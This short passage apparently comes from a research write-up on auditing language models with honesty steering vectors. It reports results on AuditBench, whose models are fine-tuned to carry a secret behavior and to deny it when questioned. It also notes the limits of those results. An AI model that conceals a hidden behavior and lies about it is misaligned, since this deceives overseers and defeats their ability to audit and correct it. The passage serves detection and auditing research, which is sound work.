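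Steering can also help auditors find control that someone has hidden in a model's weights. AuditBench consists of models fine-tuned to have a secret behavior and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator identified the behavior about 80% to 90% of the time with the honesty vectors from the Llama-3.3-70B experiments, compared with about 40% with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. Those behaviors came from fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that honesty steering would expose a behavior produced by another steering vector.
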